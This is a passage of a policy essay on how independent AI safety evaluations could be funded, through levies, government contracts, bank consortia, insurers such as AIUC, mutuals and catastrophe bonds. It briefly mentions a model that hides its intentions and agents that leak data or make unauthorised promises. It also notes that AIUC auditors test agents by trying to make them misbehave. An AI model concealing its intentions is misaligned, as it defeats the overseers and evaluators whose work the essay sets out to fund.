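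The levy wouldn't replace philanthropy. A levy on Anthropic alone would have to be about 0.8% to match the $566 million that the grantmakers in Manifund's table gave in 2025. If the law reserved a fifth of the 0.1% levy for open research, researchers would get $13.6 million a year. The evaluator in the earlier example, which made a 15% profit and put half of it into research, would need about $181 million in annual sales to provide the same amount.

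The choice of what to tax also matters. A levy on revenue would miss a company that trained a dangerous model but sold very little. A levy on capital spending, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest, could miss a developer that rents its computers. A levy on the computing power used in training would probably match the danger more closely, though developers would have to report their computing honestly. Income from any of these levies could also fall suddenly in a bad year, so the fund would need reserves.

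Bank supervision is a useful precedent. Anthropic's leaders compare embedded evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In the United States, the examiners of national banks are public employees funded by compulsory fees on those banks.

Those fees worked badly when banks could choose their supervisor. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) relied on fees from the savings banks it oversaw. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched from another federal supervisor to the OTS. Countrywide nearly collapsed in the mortgage crisis, and Congress abolished the OTS in 2010. An AI levy would have the same problem if each developer could choose which approved body to pay.

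A levy also leaves its fund exposed to politics, as the shrinking budget of the US audit regulator shows. The law could partly protect the fund by fixing the rate for several years, letting the fund keep unspent money and staggering board members' terms so that they don't all end under one president. A determined legislature could still override these protections, but an evaluator would at least have time to find other income.

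### Government contracts

Governments can buy evaluations directly, as in the European AI Office's small contract with METR. Officials choose the evaluator, and the developer can't punish it by withholding fees. A public contract can also require the evaluator to publish its methods. A government has more reason than a private buyer to insist on this, because taxpayers benefit from a good test whoever uses it.

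Governments may also find it easier to contract a private evaluator than to staff an agency of their own. Few governments would pay a civil servant as much as METR pays its best-paid staff, but a department can buy a report from people who earn that much. The department still needs some experts of its own to tell a rigorous report from a weak one.

Governments have conflicts of interest too. An official who has just promoted a domestic AI company, or a defence ministry that depends on its models, may not want to hear that those models are unsafe. A government in a dispute with a developer might prefer an alarming report. Multi-year contracts, open competition and a right to publish would help evaluators stay independent. But an evaluator that got most of its income from one ministry would still be in much the same position as one that depended on one developer.

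Government money could also shrink the private market. Anthropic's framework suggests that a government agency could eventually supplement or replace independent evaluators. That might be good for safety, but it would hurt a company that hoped to fund its research by selling evaluations. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool their money to pay evaluators. Such a fund would depend less on any one government and could keep several evaluators in business.

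### Business users

Companies that use AI could pay for evaluations together. If 40 banks each paid $250,000 a year, they would have an annual budget of $10 million, and none of them would mind if a report embarrassed the developer. They could also require the developer to give their evaluator access as a condition of buying the model, which few nonprofits can do.

Getting banks to pay is difficult because a bank that stays out of the group saves $250,000 and can probably learn the main results anyway. This problem helped end investor-paid credit ratings. Keeping the reports secret would give banks a reason to join, but then other researchers couldn't use the reports. The group might do better to publish its methods and give members early or more detailed results.

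Even together, the banks would have no financial reason to study harm to bystanders, though they might fund good work on deception.

### The case for insurers

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should not choose their own assessors, as they would under the independent verification organisation (IVO) laws now being proposed or adopted. An IVO whose clients are developers will tend to be lenient, he says, because developers can take their business elsewhere. Competition, which is supposed to improve the verifiers' methods, would then lower their standards. A liability shield would make this worse, because developers would aim to do only enough to earn the shield.

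The usual reply is that the government would revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil points out that this requires officials who can second-guess difficult technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies. If the government had plenty of such people, it would have less need for private verifiers. This objection is strong but somewhat overstated, because checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it.

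Fathom, the main promoter of the IVO model, accepts part of the criticism. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors. Fathom prefers government-licensed evaluators bound by rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Such rules could reduce the pressure on an IVO, but California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, still lets the assessed company pay the assessor.

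Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers evaluate them. An insurer that cleared a dangerous model would have to pay for the damage. It could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an outside evaluator that answered to the insurer instead of the developer. It would monitor the developer throughout the policy, and could insist on fixes or reassess the premium when the developer started a major training run. The developer would still provide the money through its premiums, but would no longer choose its evaluator.

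Weil supports this with the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which built its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay UL now, and Weil thinks this works because a faulty lamp or toaster usually hurts the person who bought it. AI can badly hurt people who never bought it, so customers won't put the same pressure on developers.

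Insurers have a stronger incentive to fund evaluations that prevent accidents within the policy limit than those that prevent much larger disasters. Suppose an insurer sells a developer $50 million of cover, and there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost $40 million. Expected claims are $800,000 a year. If a $300,000 evaluation leads to fixes that halve the chance of the accident, the insurer saves $400,000 a year on average, so it should pay for the evaluation. Now suppose there is also a 0.1% annual chance of a $5 billion disaster. Halving that chance would save society $2.5 million a year on average, but it would save the insurer only $25,000 because the policy pays no more than $50 million. The insurer would therefore not buy a $300,000 evaluation that reduced only the risk of disaster.

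Weil accepts that insurers won't price the most extreme risks properly, and therefore calls for insurers to disclose their risk assessments, liability when those assessments are false, and continued public oversight of extreme risks. Weil also argues that many of the same precautions, including containment, protection against theft and close monitoring of AI agents, help prevent both small and large disasters. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since better containment would have helped there and would help against a more dangerous model. The overlap is smaller for a model that hides its intentions or gives accurate advice on making a weapon, because these might not lead to any insurance claims before a catastrophe.

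### How the AI Underwriting Company works

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up whose founders include former staff of Anthropic and METR, combines a safety standard, audits and insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for AI agents in areas such as security, privacy and reliability. An auditor checks an agent against the standard, partly by trying to make the agent misbehave. A business whose agent passes can buy insurance against losses the agent causes.

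A bank considering a customer-service agent from a young company may worry that the agent will leak account details or promise refunds it shouldn't. A certificate shows the bank that somebody has tested the agent, and insurance means that somebody will pay if the test missed something. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, attributes the boom in AI insurance start-ups to this lack of trust between new AI vendors and cautious business customers. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC but did the research before joining.

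The seller of the AI still pays for the audit and the premium, and AIUC earns more if more sellers want its certificate. The cost of claims should keep AIUC strict. But if another insurer backed the policies and AIUC mainly earned commissions, a bad audit would cost AIUC much less. Strict auditing would then depend on the other insurer noticing bad audits and complaining.

AIUC could still pay for useful research. An insurer with many policies would learn which test results predict claims, and hardly anyone in AI evaluation has such evidence. This could help with the lemons problem, since tests that predicted claims would be worth more. But AIUC's customers mostly want to deploy ordinary business agents, so the evidence would mostly be about leaks and costly mistakes. AIUC would also have a commercial reason not to share the evidence with competing insurers.

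### What insurers are doing

Most big insurers seem more interested in avoiding AI risk than in measuring it, and an insurer that excludes AI from its policies has no reason to pay for an evaluation. In 2026, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). State regulators have approved over 80% of requests for such exclusions.

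Some insurers do cover AI explicitly. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask how applicants govern their use of AI. But these specialist policies cover no more than $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion, five times that amount, and is paying it out of its own funds. Insurance is therefore a long way from making developers pay for the harm in a serious accident.

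Insurers are cautious because they don't know how often AI accidents will happen or how bad the worst could be, and they can't see which models a client uses or whether its safeguards exist. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once. Evaluators could provide some of the missing information, but this creates a circular problem. A Fortune article (2026) argues that insurers can't cover catastrophic AI risks until they have assessments from a trusted third party, while Weil hopes that insurers will pay for those assessments. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs first, so that insurers have something to rely on.

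The law could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to use a licensed IVO and letting the insurer choose it. Weil thinks the FRONTIER Act would need only an amendment to connect its licensed verifiers with insurance. Insurers could then start with small policies and raise the limits as they learned which evaluations were useful.

### The record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is the closest precedent. It took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS concludes that insurers never developed a way to verify their clients' security well enough to improve it. For a long time they relied on questionnaires that clients filled in themselves. Trout is more optimistic because insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously and require certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication. These measures help, but they came late and mostly spread methods that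 security experts already recommended.

Cyber insurers also make money while basing many premiums on crude measures such as a client's size and industry. Trout sees some benefit in this, since premiums that rise with a company's activity discourage it from taking on too much risk. But it is bad for safety research, because an insurer that can profit by looking up a client's size has little reason to pay for a better evaluation.

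Liability insurance can lead to information being hidden. After a cyberattack, some insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because written findings might help someone prove negligence. An AI insurer could similarly discourage a developer from examining a dangerous model closely. Laws that require companies to report incidents would help, as disclosure laws have in cybersecurity.

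### Losses too large to insure

Large developers can avoid an outside insurer's scrutiny by insuring themselves. Google and Microsoft already own captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. If a law required insurance but accepted captives, the developer would again control the body that assessed it.

Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. AI developers would insure each other, and their premiums could pay for inspections and safety research that benefit them all. The American nuclear industry has used a mutual and a joint insurance pool for decades. Its insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. This is the best evidence that insurers can judge the risk of rare disasters when their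 own money is at stake.

An AI mutual would have far fewer members than most mutuals, so each developer would have more influence over it. In a mutual of six, members could easily become lenient with each other. But unlike members of an ordinary voluntary pool, they would have to pay for each other's accidents.

A proposal in Lawfare would use the same incentive for catastrophes by making frontier developers jointly liable for damage that the responsible company couldn't afford. If one of six developers caused $60 billion of damage beyond what it could pay, the other five would each owe $12 billion. If every developer had a 0.1% chance of causing such a disaster each year, each would face an expected cost of $60 million a year from its rivals' disasters. Each would then have a good reason to help pay for strict evaluations of its rivals, and no developer has such a reason today.

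Investors could also take on some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, on which the developer pays investors regular interest unless a defined disaster happens, in which case they may lose their money. Investors would want independent evidence before setting a price, so they might pay for evaluations. The contract would have to define an AI catastrophe clearly enough to prevent disputes over whether one had happened, which is easier to do for an earthquake.

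No private arrangement could cover every possible loss. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Governments could cover losses above a certain level, as the American government does for terrorism insurance. Because public money would then be at risk, the government would have a financial reason to fund evaluations of the most serious dangers. Such a guarantee could also make developers and insurers less careful, unless the government charged for it and withheld it from any developer that refused an independent evaluation.
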